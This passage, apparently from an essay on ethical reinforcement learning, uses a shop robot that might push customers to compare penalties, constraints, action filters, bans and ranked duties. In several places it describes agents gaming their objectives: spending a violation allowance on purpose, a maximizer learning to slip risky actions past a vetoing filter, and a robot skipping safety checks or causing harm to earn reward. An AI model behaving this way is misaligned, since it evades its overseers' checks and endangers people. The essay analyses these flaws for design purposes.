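
That last kind of offsetting comes from adding the task reward and the penalty. A large enough gain in one always outweighs a fixed loss in the other. Adding also makes ten pushes on one trip equivalent to one push on each of ten trips. A nonlinear rule can avoid both results.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) count the task return almost in full if the number of violations in an episode (one run of the task, such as one trip to the store) stays within a set tolerance. Beyond the tolerance, the return counts for almost nothing, and each violation also carries a penalty. Their strictest setting has a tolerance of zero and a penalty of 10 per violation.

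In the store, a single push under this setting multiplies the task return by about 0.0025. Pushing then scores about −10 for the last carton and about −9.5 on the urgent errand. Leaving scores about −2 in both cases, so the robot leaves. It still goes shopping in a crowd. With a 2% chance of a knock, asking has an expected score of about 16.4, because in an accident the robot loses its return for the trip plus 10 points, instead of 1,000. One setting handles all four situations and the crowd, and the designer does not need to know how valuable the errand is. However, the multiplier never reaches zero, so an item worth more than about 3,200 would again make pushing worthwhile.

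Under the gate, a robot that has already knocked into someone by accident has almost nothing left to gain from the carton, and may as well abandon the errand. The designer could allow one violation per trip to cover accidents, but the robot could then use the allowance deliberately. In their more tolerant settings, Singh and colleagues deduct only 1 point for a violation within the allowance, and they chose a low penalty so that agents would use the allowance. With that penalty, the store robot would push the silent shopper, scoring about 17 instead of 14.

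Singh and colleagues tested the gate in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and can earn more reward by behaving badly. In one task, it can kill harmless animals for food instead of farming. They compared the gate with fixed penalties, weighted sums, and an adjustable penalty tied to a limit on average violations. The four methods were indistinguishable in average return and average violations.

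The difference showed in the worst episodes. With an allowance of one violation per episode and average returns matched, agents trained with the gate averaged 1.04 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, while those trained with weighted sums averaged 2.20. To check that the gate was responsible, Singh and colleagues gave weighted-sum agents the same running tally of rewards and violations that the gated agents could see. The tally alone did not produce the effect. The worst trips are the ones that matter to a shopper, because a robot's good behaviour towards earlier customers does not help someone it has knocked down.

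Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, use smooth curves instead of a gate. One of their functions takes the logarithm of gains and makes losses grow exponentially. In the store example, it reduces the urgent errand's 198 points to about 5.3 and turns a push penalty of 3 into a loss of about 19. That penalty is enough in all four situations, whereas a plain sum needed a penalty of more than 200.

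Their experiments were less favourable. In four small grid worlds, they compared the new functions with an existing method that secures a minimum level of safety before pursuing the task. The best of the new functions performed about as well as the existing method after training, but results during training varied by world. In a world where the agent must deliver bottles without breaking any, the logarithmic function scored 6.54, against 1.81 for the existing method. In a box-moving puzzle, where the quickest push leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, it scored −10.29 against 10.76.

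When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety penalties in the puzzle by ten, the logarithmic function's score rose to 10.92, because the original penalties had been too small. A nonlinear rule widens the range of weights that work, but a designer can still choose a weight outside that range.

### Where the numbers could come from

Rigley and colleagues object to programmers inventing these numbers at all. They propose taking the values from mathematical models that specialists already use. They tested the idea with simulated drones on 20-by-20 grids. One drone delivered disaster aid, another crossed a game reserve without scaring the animals, and the third carried a defibrillator to a patient. For each job, they compared one modelled reward with five hand-set versions in five grids.

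The modelled and hand-set rewards differed most in the game reserve. The modelled reward used standard equations for predator and prey populations, and the drone using it disturbed no wildlife in any of the five grids. Drones with hand-set rewards often disturbed animals even though they lost points for doing so, just as the store robot pushes when the penalty is too small. In the disaster case, the modelled reward beat the hand-set average for total damage relieved in four grids out of five, but some hand-set versions did better than the modelled reward. In the defibrillator case, the modelled reward only equalled the best hand-set reward, which was a penalty of 1 point per step.

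The comparison somewhat favours the modelled rewards, because Rigley and colleagues judged the disaster and defibrillator drones by the same formulas that supplied those rewards. They also acknowledge that a single programmer wrote all the hand-set versions. The firmest result is that the hand-set rewards varied widely in how well they worked, which is a reason not to trust any one designer's choice of 5 or 25.

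A model of injuries could estimate how likely a push of a given force is to make the shopper fall. The designer would then have a principled reason to penalise a hard shove more than a nudge, but would still have to decide how many minutes of the owner's time a bruise is worth. There is also no accepted formula for the insult of being shoved. Even in the drone experiments, Rigley and colleagues had to choose the reward for reaching the destination by hand.

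### Whether a penalty puts pushing up for sale

Some people will object to the whole approach because it still allows pushing when the owner values the errand highly enough. With a penalty weight of 25, the robot will push anyone aside for an item worth more than 25. The penalty also does not compensate the shopper, since the points are only subtracted from the robot's internal score.

The reply is that people make such trades all the time. Passengers squeeze past one another to get off a train, and a person in a hurry may brush against a stranger without doing anything seriously wrong. A robot that gave contact an infinite penalty could not enter a busy shop. Smith and colleagues' function fits this everyday judgement because it squares the severity of the violation. If a light brush has a severity of 1 and a hard shove a severity of 6, the penalties are 1 and 36 points. For the last carton,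 where the gap is 20 points, the robot would accept a brush but not a shove.

This reply justifies weighing minor contact against the task, but it does not justify shoving someone because the owner needs milk. Squaring the violation only increases the penalty for a shove, and on the urgent errand, with a gap of 200, the robot would still shove the shopper. People who squeeze past each other on a train do not usually throw someone to the floor because they have an important appointment. At least for ordinary purposes, they do not weigh some acts against their goals at all.

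The objection is therefore strongest when the penalty is fixed and the owner can raise an item's value at will. A designer can weaken it by capping the value of any errand. If no item could be worth more than 20 points, a penalty weight of 25 would rule out deliberate pushes in every version of the store, and a 2% risk of a knock would lower the robot's expected score by only half a point per trip. The cap would also apply when the owner sends the robot for urgently needed medicine.

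## Limiting or forbidding pushes

With a penalty, the designer sets the price of a push and the robot works out how many pushes are worth that price. The designer could set the number instead. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, develops the standard framework for this, in which a controller optimises one objective while keeping others within fixed limits. For the store, the problem becomes:

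maximise the expected task return, provided that the expected number of pushes per trip ≤ push limit

The task reward goes back to its original form, with no penalty for pushing.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and only one carton is left. A policy that pushes with probability *p* returns −2 + 20*p*, so the robot does best to push as often as the limit allows, which is on one trip in twenty. Its expected return is then 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × (−2) = −1. The robot has to choose at random to get this return, because always pushing breaks the limit and never pushing returns only −2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains that a constrained Markov decision process may have no deterministic optimal policy, whereas an ordinary one always does.

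Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would add 0.2 to the return, or 20 points per extra push. The equivalent penalty weight is therefore 20, the same as the value gap. But without the limit, no penalty weight would make pushing on 5% of trips the single best policy. At a weight of 20, the robot's amended return is −2 + 20*p* − 20*p*, which equals −2 for every *p*, so all rates of pushing are equally good. At a weight of 19 the robot always pushes, and at 21 it never does.

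*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a patrol task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place. With almost any choice of weights, the best policy neglects at least one region. At the one choice that avoids this, all policies get the same score, including the worst ones. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each sign equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, so knowing how the opponent plays does not help a player choose.

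Random pushing is also hard to defend to the shopper who gets pushed, because the robot could only explain that its random number came up. Szepesvári thinks that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell", because it raises questions of accountability. But a policy without randomness is harder to compute. Even checking whether such a policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large problems. The store robot could avoid randomness by counting its last-carton trips and pushing on every twentieth one, but the shopper pushed on that trip would probably not find this fairer.

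### Where the robot spends its limit

A household robot would probably have one limit on pushes across all its trips, and it would push where pushing gains the most. Suppose 5% of trips are last-carton trips, where a push gains 20 points, and the rest are in the ordinary aisle, where a push gains 1 point. With an average limit of 0.05 pushes per trip, the optimal policy pushes on every last-carton trip and on no others. Its average return is 0.95 × 17 + 0.05 × 18 = 17.05, compared with 16.05 if it never pushes.

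A limit that seems strict therefore gives no protection to the shopper reaching for the last carton. An inspector who checked trips at random would find no pushes on 95% of them.

If the designer halved the limit to 0.025, the robot would push on a randomly chosen half of its last-carton trips. If the designer doubled it to 0.1, the robot would push on all last-carton trips and about 5% of ordinary ones. In either case, the robot leaves the decision to chance in only one of the two situations. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves more generally that, for long-run averages, a policy subject to *K* limits never needs to randomise in more than *K* states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for discounted returns. So an optimal policy may use chance, but not to spread the risk evenly among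 shoppers.

How the robot treats one shopper also depends on how often it meets others. If last-carton trips rose from 5% to 10% of the total, the robot would push on only half of them. Szepesvári makes the general point that the best policy in a constrained problem can change with the mix of starting states. An owner could exploit this by sending the robot on twenty extra errands to empty aisles, which would add one push to its allowance.

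Besides limits on an average over trips, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes limits on the average per step, on the probability that a total stays below some number, and on each step separately. Pushes come in whole numbers, so limiting every single trip to 0.05 pushes would ban them. Requiring 95% of trips to be free of pushes is the same as an average limit of 0.05 pushes per trip if the robot can push only once per trip. But if it could push three people on one trip, the average limit would allow such trips one time in sixty, while the 95% rule would allow them one time in twenty.

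The table compares three rules for a robot that finds the last carton on 5% of its trips.

| Rule | Best policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 pushes per trip, on average | Push on every last-carton trip | 17.05 |
| At most a 5% chance of a push in each encounter | Push on one trip in twenty in both situations | 16.15 |
| No push on any trip | Never push | 16.05 |

The second rule earns the owner 0.9 points less per trip than the first, and it cuts the risk to the shopper at the last carton from 100% to 5%. The limit still applies to each encounter separately, so a customer who met the robot every week would have a 93% chance of being pushed at least once in a year. To limit each person's total risk, the robot would have to recognise customers and keep a record of them, and some customers might object to that more than to an occasional push.

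### Training a robot to stay within a limit

The designer usually does not know the value gap, so a common approach is to let the training algorithm adjust the penalty weight. The algorithm raises the weight when the robot pushes more often than the limit allows and lowers it when the robot pushes less often. Researchers call this a Lagrangian method, after the mathematical technique of replacing a limit with an adjustable penalty. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy adapts quickly to the current weight, while the weight rises slowly until the policy meets the limit.

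In the last-carton example, suppose the weight starts at 0, and after each trip it changes by the number of pushes on that trip minus 0.05. The robot always follows the best policy for the current weight and does not push if there is a tie. It pushes on each of the first 22 trips, adding 0.95 to the weight each time, until the weight reaches 20.9. Then it stops pushing, and the weight falls by 0.05 per trip. After 19 trips without a push, the weight is 19.95, so the robot pushes again and the weight returns to 20.9. This cycle then repeats every 20 trips.

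The robot pushes on 5% of trips overall, as the limit requires, but at any moment it follows either "always push" or "never push". A designer who stopped the training and kept the latest policy would get one of these two. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same switching in their patrol task. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the agent meets its limits in the long run if the weights keep changing while it works after training. The weights then record how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. In the store, a robot that had left the last 19 shoppers alone would be due to push the next one.

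Szepesvári argues that the problem lies partly in whether the policy or the weight adapts faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settled on the right mixture of actions when it changed slowly and the weight changed quickly. When the speeds were reversed, it kept swinging between the extremes. He says that almost all papers on learning with two speeds use a fast policy and a slow weight, but that he has not seen a complete analysis of the version he prefers.

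A method that meets the limit in the long run may still exceed it during training. The store robot pushes 70 times in its first thousand trips, when a 5% limit would suggest 50. The extra pushes do no harm in a simulator, but they matter if the robot learns among real customers. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) criticizes Lagrangian methods for this and argues that a method should ideally respect the limit throughout training.

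Constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the policy in small steps and picks each step so that the estimated number of violations stays within a limit. With a limit of 5%, a store robot that started out never pushing might move to pushing on 1% of last-carton trips, then 2%, and stop near 5%. The estimates come from a sample of trips, so the true rate can slightly exceed the limit. The limit still applies only to the average, so it does not change which shoppers the robot pushes.

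Automatic adjustment may not improve behaviour much, since on average it did no better than fixed penalties in the survival-game experiments of Singh and colleagues. Its main benefit may be that the designer can choose an acceptable number of violations instead of guessing a penalty weight.

### Taking the push off the menu

For a designer who wants no deliberate pushes at all, it is simpler to stop the robot from choosing them. An action filter does this in four steps:

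1. It reads the current state.
2. It checks each available action against a rule.
3. It deletes the actions that break the rule.
4. The robot chooses the best action from those that remain.

When pushing is removed from its options, the robot asks in the ordinary aisle, waits behind the silent shopper, and leaves in the last-carton case and on the urgent errand. Multiplying the task rewards by ten would not change this, because the filter does not weigh the push against anything. The filter also makes random choices unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) shows that when limits apply at every step, and some policy can satisfy them, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary problem without limits that has a suitable reward.

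However, a filter that deletes only the final shove can act too late. So far, the robot has always been able to stop. Suppose instead that it rolls down the aisle at up to three squares per step and can change its speed by only one square per step. To stop from speed 3, it rolls two squares, then one, so it needs three clear squares. If a shopper is standing three squares ahead, only two squares are clear, and the robot cannot stop in time.

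The filter deletes "keep going", because that would hit the shopper in the next step, but it allows "brake". The robot rolls two squares and is now right behind the shopper at speed 2. It must move at least one square in the next step, so every available action ends in a collision, even though the filter never allowed an action that caused immediate contact.

A better filter accounts for later collisions, and a designer can build one by working backwards from them. The designer first marks every state in which the robot hits the shopper, then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until no more states can be marked. The filter deletes any action that could lead to a marked state. In this example, the search marks "speed 3, shopper three squares ahead". A robot at speed 3 with the shopper six squares ahead has to brake immediately, because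 keeping its speed would take it into that marked state.

If the robot starts in an unmarked state, it always has at least one action that leads to another unmarked state, so it never hits the shopper. This guarantee depends on the filter's model of the store. If the floor is wet and the robot needs four squares to stop, the filter will let it go too fast. The model also has to include what the shopper might do. If the shopper could step one square towards the robot at every step, the robot would need five clear squares instead of three to be sure of stopping in time.

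In a crowd, that kind of caution can cause what Trautman and Krause called the freezing robot problem in 2010. As the robot becomes less certain where people will walk, its planner eventually classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours in a crowd that people walk through without trouble.

The filter could tolerate a small risk, but it may still be too restrictive. Suppose it allows a path with up to a 5% chance of contact, and predicts a 1% chance for each shopper the robot passes. The robot may then pass five shoppers but not six. Trautman and Krause argued that the prediction is wrong because it ignores that people make room for each other and would do the same for a robot. If accounting for this reduces the predicted chance to 0.1% per shopper, the robot may pass 51.

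I think they are right about the prediction, but the robot must not exploit it. Otherwise the robot could bully shoppers out of its way without touching them, and the filter would count this as safe.

### A limit of zero

A push limit of zero is an example of what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his account, other people's rights restrict what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Trying to minimize the total number of rights violations would instead treat respect for rights as a goal.

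The difference matters if a fight breaks out in the store and the robot could prevent five shoves by shoving one bystander. A robot that loses points for every shove in the store, whoever commits it, will shove the bystander, while a robot that is forbidden to push anyone will not, even though this results in four more shoves. Some people find this perverse, but a shopper might reasonably feel safer around a robot that would never push her for someone else's benefit.

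Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that if an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, something is much more likely to be wrong with its goals than the killing is to be justified. An absolute ban would then improve its behaviour even if exceptions exist in theory, so this argument does not depend on whether Nozick was right. The same argument applies on a smaller scale in the store. When the robot calculates that an errand justifies knocking someone down, the most likely explanation may be that someone entered the task reward incorrectly, for example as 200 instead of 20.

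A ban is harder to apply to risks. Suppose every visit to the store carries a 0.1% chance that the robot accidentally knocks someone over. If the limit on expected knocks is zero, the robot is not allowed to go shopping, so it stays at home and earns a return of 0 instead of about 17. Gu and colleagues also warn that a limit of zero can lead to poor task performance.

Training has the same problem. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues requires a policy that stays below the limit by some margin, which is impossible when the limit is zero knocks. If the algorithm adjusted the penalty weight as before, each knock would raise the weight and nothing would lower it. Eventually the weight would be high enough that the robot would stay at home.

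The designer could instead tell the robot to ignore risks as small as 0.1%. The robot could then go shopping every day. But over 1,000 visits, the chance of at least one knock is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. One robot would take almost three years to make that many visits, but a company with 1,000 robots would make them in a day.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used this kind of problem to attack absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolute rule forbids killing the innocent, but nobody is certain whether he is innocent. The rule forbids far too much if any chance of innocence rules out shooting, and almost nothing if only certainty does. The natural compromise is to allow the shot when the chance of innocence is below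 a set threshold.

Jackson and Smith then add a second skier, who threatens another group. Each skier's chance of being innocent is just below the threshold, so the rule allows each shot. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so the rule forbids shooting both. It is hard to see how someone could follow a rule that allows each of two acts but forbids doing both.

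A store robot with a threshold of 1% would have the same problem. Each visit carries a risk of 0.1%, so the rule allows it. Ten visits carry a combined risk of just under 1%, but eleven carry about 1.1%. The rule would allow each visit on its own but forbid a plan to make eleven visits in a fortnight.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that a defender of such rules can consider the risk to each person separately. Each skier has a claim against being shot, and the presence of the other skier does not make that claim stronger. If the robot meets different shoppers on each visit, nobody's risk exceeds 0.1%, and the robot is permitted to shop for years even though it will probably knock somebody over eventually. Most of us likewise consider driving permissible although we know that some drivers will hit someone. This approach does not settle what to do about a regular customer who meets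 the robot on all 1,000 visits and faces the whole 63% risk herself.

### Barrington's rounded ban

Barrington proposes a different solution for AI systems. The system calculates the expected duty violation for each act, which is the violation's severity multiplied by its probability. It rounds this to the nearest multiple of some number *n* and picks the act with the smallest rounded violation. If several acts tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value. His example is driving to the supermarket, where the small risk of killing someone rounds to zero, so the choice depends on the value of the trip.

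In the store, let a knock or a push count as 1 and let *n* be 0.01. A visit with a 0.1% risk has an expected violation of 0.001, which rounds to zero, so the robot may go. A deliberate push has an expected violation of 1, which no item is valuable enough to offset. On the urgent errand, the robot would therefore leave rather than push, even if the item were worth a million points. Rare disasters still count because the robot rounds the expected violation rather than the probability. A 0.1% chance of toppling a shelf onto twenty people has an expected violation of 0.02, which is above *n*, so the robot could not ignore it.

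The choice of *n* greatly affects what the robot may do, and Barrington leaves it to the context. He recognises that an agent could split one forbidden risk into many small ones, and suggests that the rounding could become finer as the agent takes more risks to prevent this. With *n* at 0.01, the robot would use up the allowance of 0.005 in about five visits, and a strict record would then keep it at home permanently. If the record started afresh each week, the robot could keep shopping, but the 63% risk would return. Even with the rounding, somebody has to decide how much accidental harm to accept over a robot's lifetime.

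Barrington accepts another odd result, which he illustrates with a case in which Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is in place, pulling the trigger kills Amber but prevents many other deaths. If not, it only frightens her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew the chamber in place was loaded, he would be forbidden to pull the trigger, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But if he does not know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he ought to pull the trigger because he might save lives.

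This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if an act is right whichever way an uncertain fact turns out, it is also right while the fact is unknown. Barrington thinks the violation makes sense, because uncertainty can keep the risk low enough to escape the ban while the act still has a possible benefit. I find it more worrying than he does, because it gives Ronnie a reason not to check the chamber. Once he knew, he could no longer act for the lives at stake. The model can therefore sometimes reward a robot for skipping a check that a designer would want it to make before moving.

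Barrington suggests two ways to train such a system. The first is to penalise risky acts even when they turn out well, so a robot that raced past a shopper and narrowly missed her would lose points. The second uses two modules. A "maximizer" proposes actions to get as much reward as possible, and a "vetoer" blocks those with unacceptable risks, much as an action filter does. He expects the maximizer to stop proposing actions the vetoer will block. It might also learn to propose actions whose risks the vetoer underestimates, and he acknowledges in a related discussion that a system may look for loopholes in its duties.

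### What a single reward cannot express

Reinforcement learning usually starts from the idea that a single reward is enough to express a goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

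A Markovian reward generally cannot express a task that includes a limit on pushes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, say that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task does. They prove that when a task has several aims, a reward can do this only if the task amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those aims. A task with a push limit does not, except in special cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit.

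In the case of the last carton, the best policy under a limit of 0.05 pushes 5% of the time. Pushing more often is better up to that point, because the robot gets more milk, and worse beyond it, because the robot is breaking the limit. No reward that depends only on the current state and action can produce this ranking, because the expected return under any such reward is a straight line in the probability of pushing, so it cannot peak at 5%.

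*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for a broad class of problems, including constrained ones, as long as the reward does not change over time. The conclusion does not apply to the training example, because the adjustable weight changes the reward from trip to trip.

The full ranking of policies matters even to a designer who wants a total ban. Skalse and Abate note that some reward can make any single policy optimal, provided the policy does not depend on chance or on the past. "Never push" is such a policy, and a large enough penalty makes it optimal. They still insist on the full ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

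In the silent shopper case with a penalty weight of 25, a half-trained robot that never pushes but wastes a step has a return of 13. Another half-trained robot wastes no steps but pushes on 1% of trips, so its amended return is 14 + 0.01 × 4 − 0.01 × 25 = 13.79. The second robot ranks higher under the penalty, though it would rank lower under a ban. If training stopped at this point, a designer who relied on the penalty would keep the robot that pushes people.

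Skalse and Abate also consider modal tasks, which are requirements about what could happen, such as always being able to return to the starting point. The look-ahead filter enforces one: the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches the shopper. For any one store, the designer could express this with an ordinary reward by working out which speeds are too fast at each distance and penalising them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a task in every environment. On a freshly mopped floor, the designer's list of safe speeds would be wrong, whereas a filter given the new stopping distance could repeat its backward search.

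## Ranking duties, and cases where pushing may be right

A designer who wants neither a price on pushing nor an outright ban can rank the robot's aims. In a strict ranking, a lower aim counts only between options that tie on every higher aim. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries work the same way: the second letter of a word matters only among words that share a first letter. For the store, two ranks are enough to start with:

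1. Keep the options with the lowest expected number of pushes.
2. Among those, choose the one with the highest expected task return.

In the ordinary aisle, asking, waiting and leaving all involve no pushes, so the robot chooses the one with the highest return, which is asking. It waits behind the silent shopper. In the last-carton case it leaves with a return of −2, and it would still leave if the carton were worth a million points, because it compares returns only between options with the same number of pushes. No fixed penalty weight can prevent pushing for every item, however valuable.

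A ban and a ranking of duties produce the same behaviour in all four situations, but they differ when the robot cannot avoid contact. Suppose a crowd surges, and the robot can only roll forward into one person or back into two. A ban that filters actions would remove both options, whereas the ranking would send the robot forward. But the ranking, like a limit of zero, handles small risks badly, because it puts staying at home first if shopping carries any chance of an accidental knock.

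### A child and a falling shelf

A child is about to pull down a heavy shelf, and a shopper stands between the robot and the child. The robot can push the shopper aside in one step and steady the shelf in the next, which is just in time. If it asks the shopper to move, the shopper moves too late. The milk is on the robot's side of the aisle, so it can take a carton at any time.

| Option | Injured children | Pushes | Task return |
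|---|---|---|---|
| Push, steady the shelf, take the milk | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Ask, arrive too late, take the milk | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Take the milk and go | 1 | 0 | 19 |

With only two ranks, the robot takes the milk and leaves. Neither rank covers injuries to the child, so the robot has no reason to stop the shelf from falling. The designer can fix this by adding a third rank, "fewest expected injuries to children", above the other two. The robot then has to push the shopper, because every other option does worse on that rank.

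Suppose the shelf is fairly stable and the child has only a 1% chance of injury. The robot still pushes, because 0 is less than 0.01, and it would push even if the chance were one in a million. This ranking would also interfere with the errand even when there is no emergency. A store with children in it always contains some tiny danger the robot could reduce, so its options would rarely tie on the top-ranked duty, and the shopper and the milk would rarely affect its choice.

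The shopper might also be frail. If a push has a 30% chance of breaking her hip, a rank that counts only injuries to children leaves out that risk. The obvious correction is to count serious injuries to anyone.

| Danger to the child | Shopper's risk from a push | Expected injuries without a push | Expected injuries with a push | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain injury | 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 | Push |
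| Certain injury | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | Push |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.005 | Push |
| 1% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.3 | No push |

The corrected rank protects the frail shopper when the danger to the child is slight. The third row is harder to accept, because there the robot shoves a healthy adult to lower the expected number of injuries by 0.005, which means preventing one injury, on average, for every two hundred people it shoves.

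If the robot treated injury risks within 0.05 of each other as tied, it would leave the shopper alone in the last two rows, but its preferences could become circular. Suppose option A has no risk and two pushes, option B has a risk of 0.04 and one push, and option C has a risk of 0.08 and no pushes. The robot would prefer B to A and C to B, because each pair is tied on risk and the preferred option has fewer pushes. But it would prefer A to C, because their risks differ by more than 0.05 and A's is lower.

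The designer can break the circle by comparing every option with the safest one available. The robot then keeps the options with risks of 0 and 0.04, and chooses 0.04 because it needs fewer pushes. But if someone blocks the riskless route, the 0.04 option becomes the safest and the 0.08 option falls within the tolerance. The robot then switches to 0.08, even though it would not have used the blocked route.

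### Duties without a fixed order

The philosopher W. D. Ross would have rejected the fixed order. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he argued that people have several basic duties, among them keeping promises, helping others, not injuring them and making up for past wrongs. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in the case at hand. The robot's duty not to push the shopper holds in the ordinary aisle but gives way when the shelf is about to crush the child. Even then the duty doesn't vanish, so the robot still owes the shopper an apology and perhaps help getting up.

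Ross's account fits the child case better than any of the rankings above. The main objection is that it gives no procedure for finding out which duty is weightier, and a programmer needs one to write into the robot's code. Ross thought the duty not to harm was usually stricter than the duty to help, but beyond that he relied on judgement about each case, and two thoughtful people can judge the same case differently.

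Threshold deontology holds that a prohibition applies whatever the benefits of breaking it, until the harm it would allow becomes bad enough. Suppose the robot may push only if doing so lowers the expected number of serious injuries by at least 0.5. It then pushes in the first two rows of the table, where the reductions are 0.995 and 0.7, but not in the other two. Unlike a penalty weight, the threshold isn't weighed against the value of the milk, so an owner can't make the robot push someone by raising the value of an errand.

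Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), objected that any such threshold is arbitrary. With a healthy shopper in the way, the robot would leave a child with a 50.4% chance of injury but save one with a 50.6% chance, and nothing about the two children explains why it treats them differently. Defenders can answer that speed limits are also arbitrary but still worth having. That seems right, but a legislature sets speed limits in public, while a robot's threshold might be one line in a configuration file.

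### Letting urgency change the order

Computer scientists have built several systems that handle more than one duty. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes the case closest to the one in the store, in which a hospital robot is delivering blood and somebody is standing in its way. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud air-horn, which clears the way at once but annoys people. Near the operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous.

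The robot has two ranked values, never to do anything dangerous and, below that, never to annoy anyone. It also has goals, which are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A setting that they call the degree of morality fixes where the goals go in the ranking:

| Degree of morality | Order of priority | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, courtesy, goals | Ask | Ask |
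| 2 | Safety, goals, courtesy | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Goals, safety, courtesy | Horn | Horn |

Hospital staff could lower the setting from 3 to 2 for an urgent delivery to surgery. Grandi and colleagues recommend ruling out a setting of 1, so that no delivery outranks safety.

Whether the robot pushes shoppers would depend on how the designer ranks pushing. If the designer ranked it with courtesy, alongside the air-horn, the robot could push people aside on any errand its owner marked as urgent. If pushing counted as a safety matter, no setting available to the owner would allow it. With an adjustable level, the designer therefore makes the moral decision by sorting acts into ranks rather than by choosing the size of a number, and people can at least read and argue about the ranks. The robot can also explain its choices easily, because whenever the ranking distinguishes two plans, a single rank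 decides between them.

The system can compare two finished plans quickly, but Grandi and colleagues prove that checking whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems. They also assume a known world in which actions never fail, and they acknowledge that their values suit requirements that a plan either satisfies or breaks, rather than matters of degree. The system therefore has no natural way to represent a 1% danger to a child.

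### After the robot has already pushed someone

With all-or-nothing values, a plan with one blast of the horn violates "never annoy anyone" just as much as a plan with ten. Once the hospital robot has sounded the horn, the courtesy rank therefore gives it no reason to stop. Similarly, if a robot followed "never push" in this form and pushed one shopper, that rule would give it no reason to avoid pushing everyone else in the aisle.

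People usually think that breaking a duty creates new ones. Somebody who knocks a shopper down should help her up, even though he should not have knocked her down. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan designed a training method that can handle such duties, and Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) summarises it. In their driving example, a car should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the one behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to open more space in front.

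Their method grew out of the restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The original bolt gives a learning agent extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this always holds" or "this eventually happens". It fails with conditional rules, because a rule such as "if someone is on the floor, help them" is true whenever nobody is on the floor. If the store robot earned 2 points for every step in which that rule held, and lost its usual 1 point per step, it would gain a point for each step it spent in an empty aisle, so it would never take the milk.

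Neufeld and her colleagues therefore switched from rewarding compliance to punishing violations. The switch also matters after a push, because a robot that earns reward for helping people up can gain by knocking them over first, as the penalty section showed. Suppose instead that the robot loses 25 points for a push and another 5 for leaving the shopper on the floor, and that helping takes one step. With the last carton, pushing and helping returns 20 − 3 − 25 = −8, pushing and walking off returns 18 − 25 − 5 = −12, and leaving without pushing returns −2, so the robot leaves. If it knocks somebody over by accident, it helps, because helping loses it 1 point instead of 5.

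The newest version, called ordered normative restraining bolts, lets the designer rank the norms. An algorithm then works out how large each punishment must be for an agent that learns optimal behaviour to violate the norms as little as possible, with the highest-ranked norms taking priority. The designer can also switch individual norms off and on again.

In one test, an agent gathering resources in a grid world had to avoid dangerous areas but also reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. The agent crossed one dangerous area because it could not otherwise have left its starting corner. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another, but it went around. A robot that behaved this way would push the shopper to reach the child, then go back to asking people to move. As with ethical embedding, the guarantee applies to agents that find the optimal policy,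 and the designer sets the ranking.

### Copying the rules from other shoppers

If a robot can learn norms by watching, nobody has to write them down. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little tried this in a simulated supermarket with shelves, carts, checkouts and up to nine shoppers. Software monitors detect norm violations, including running into another shopper and coming too close to one.

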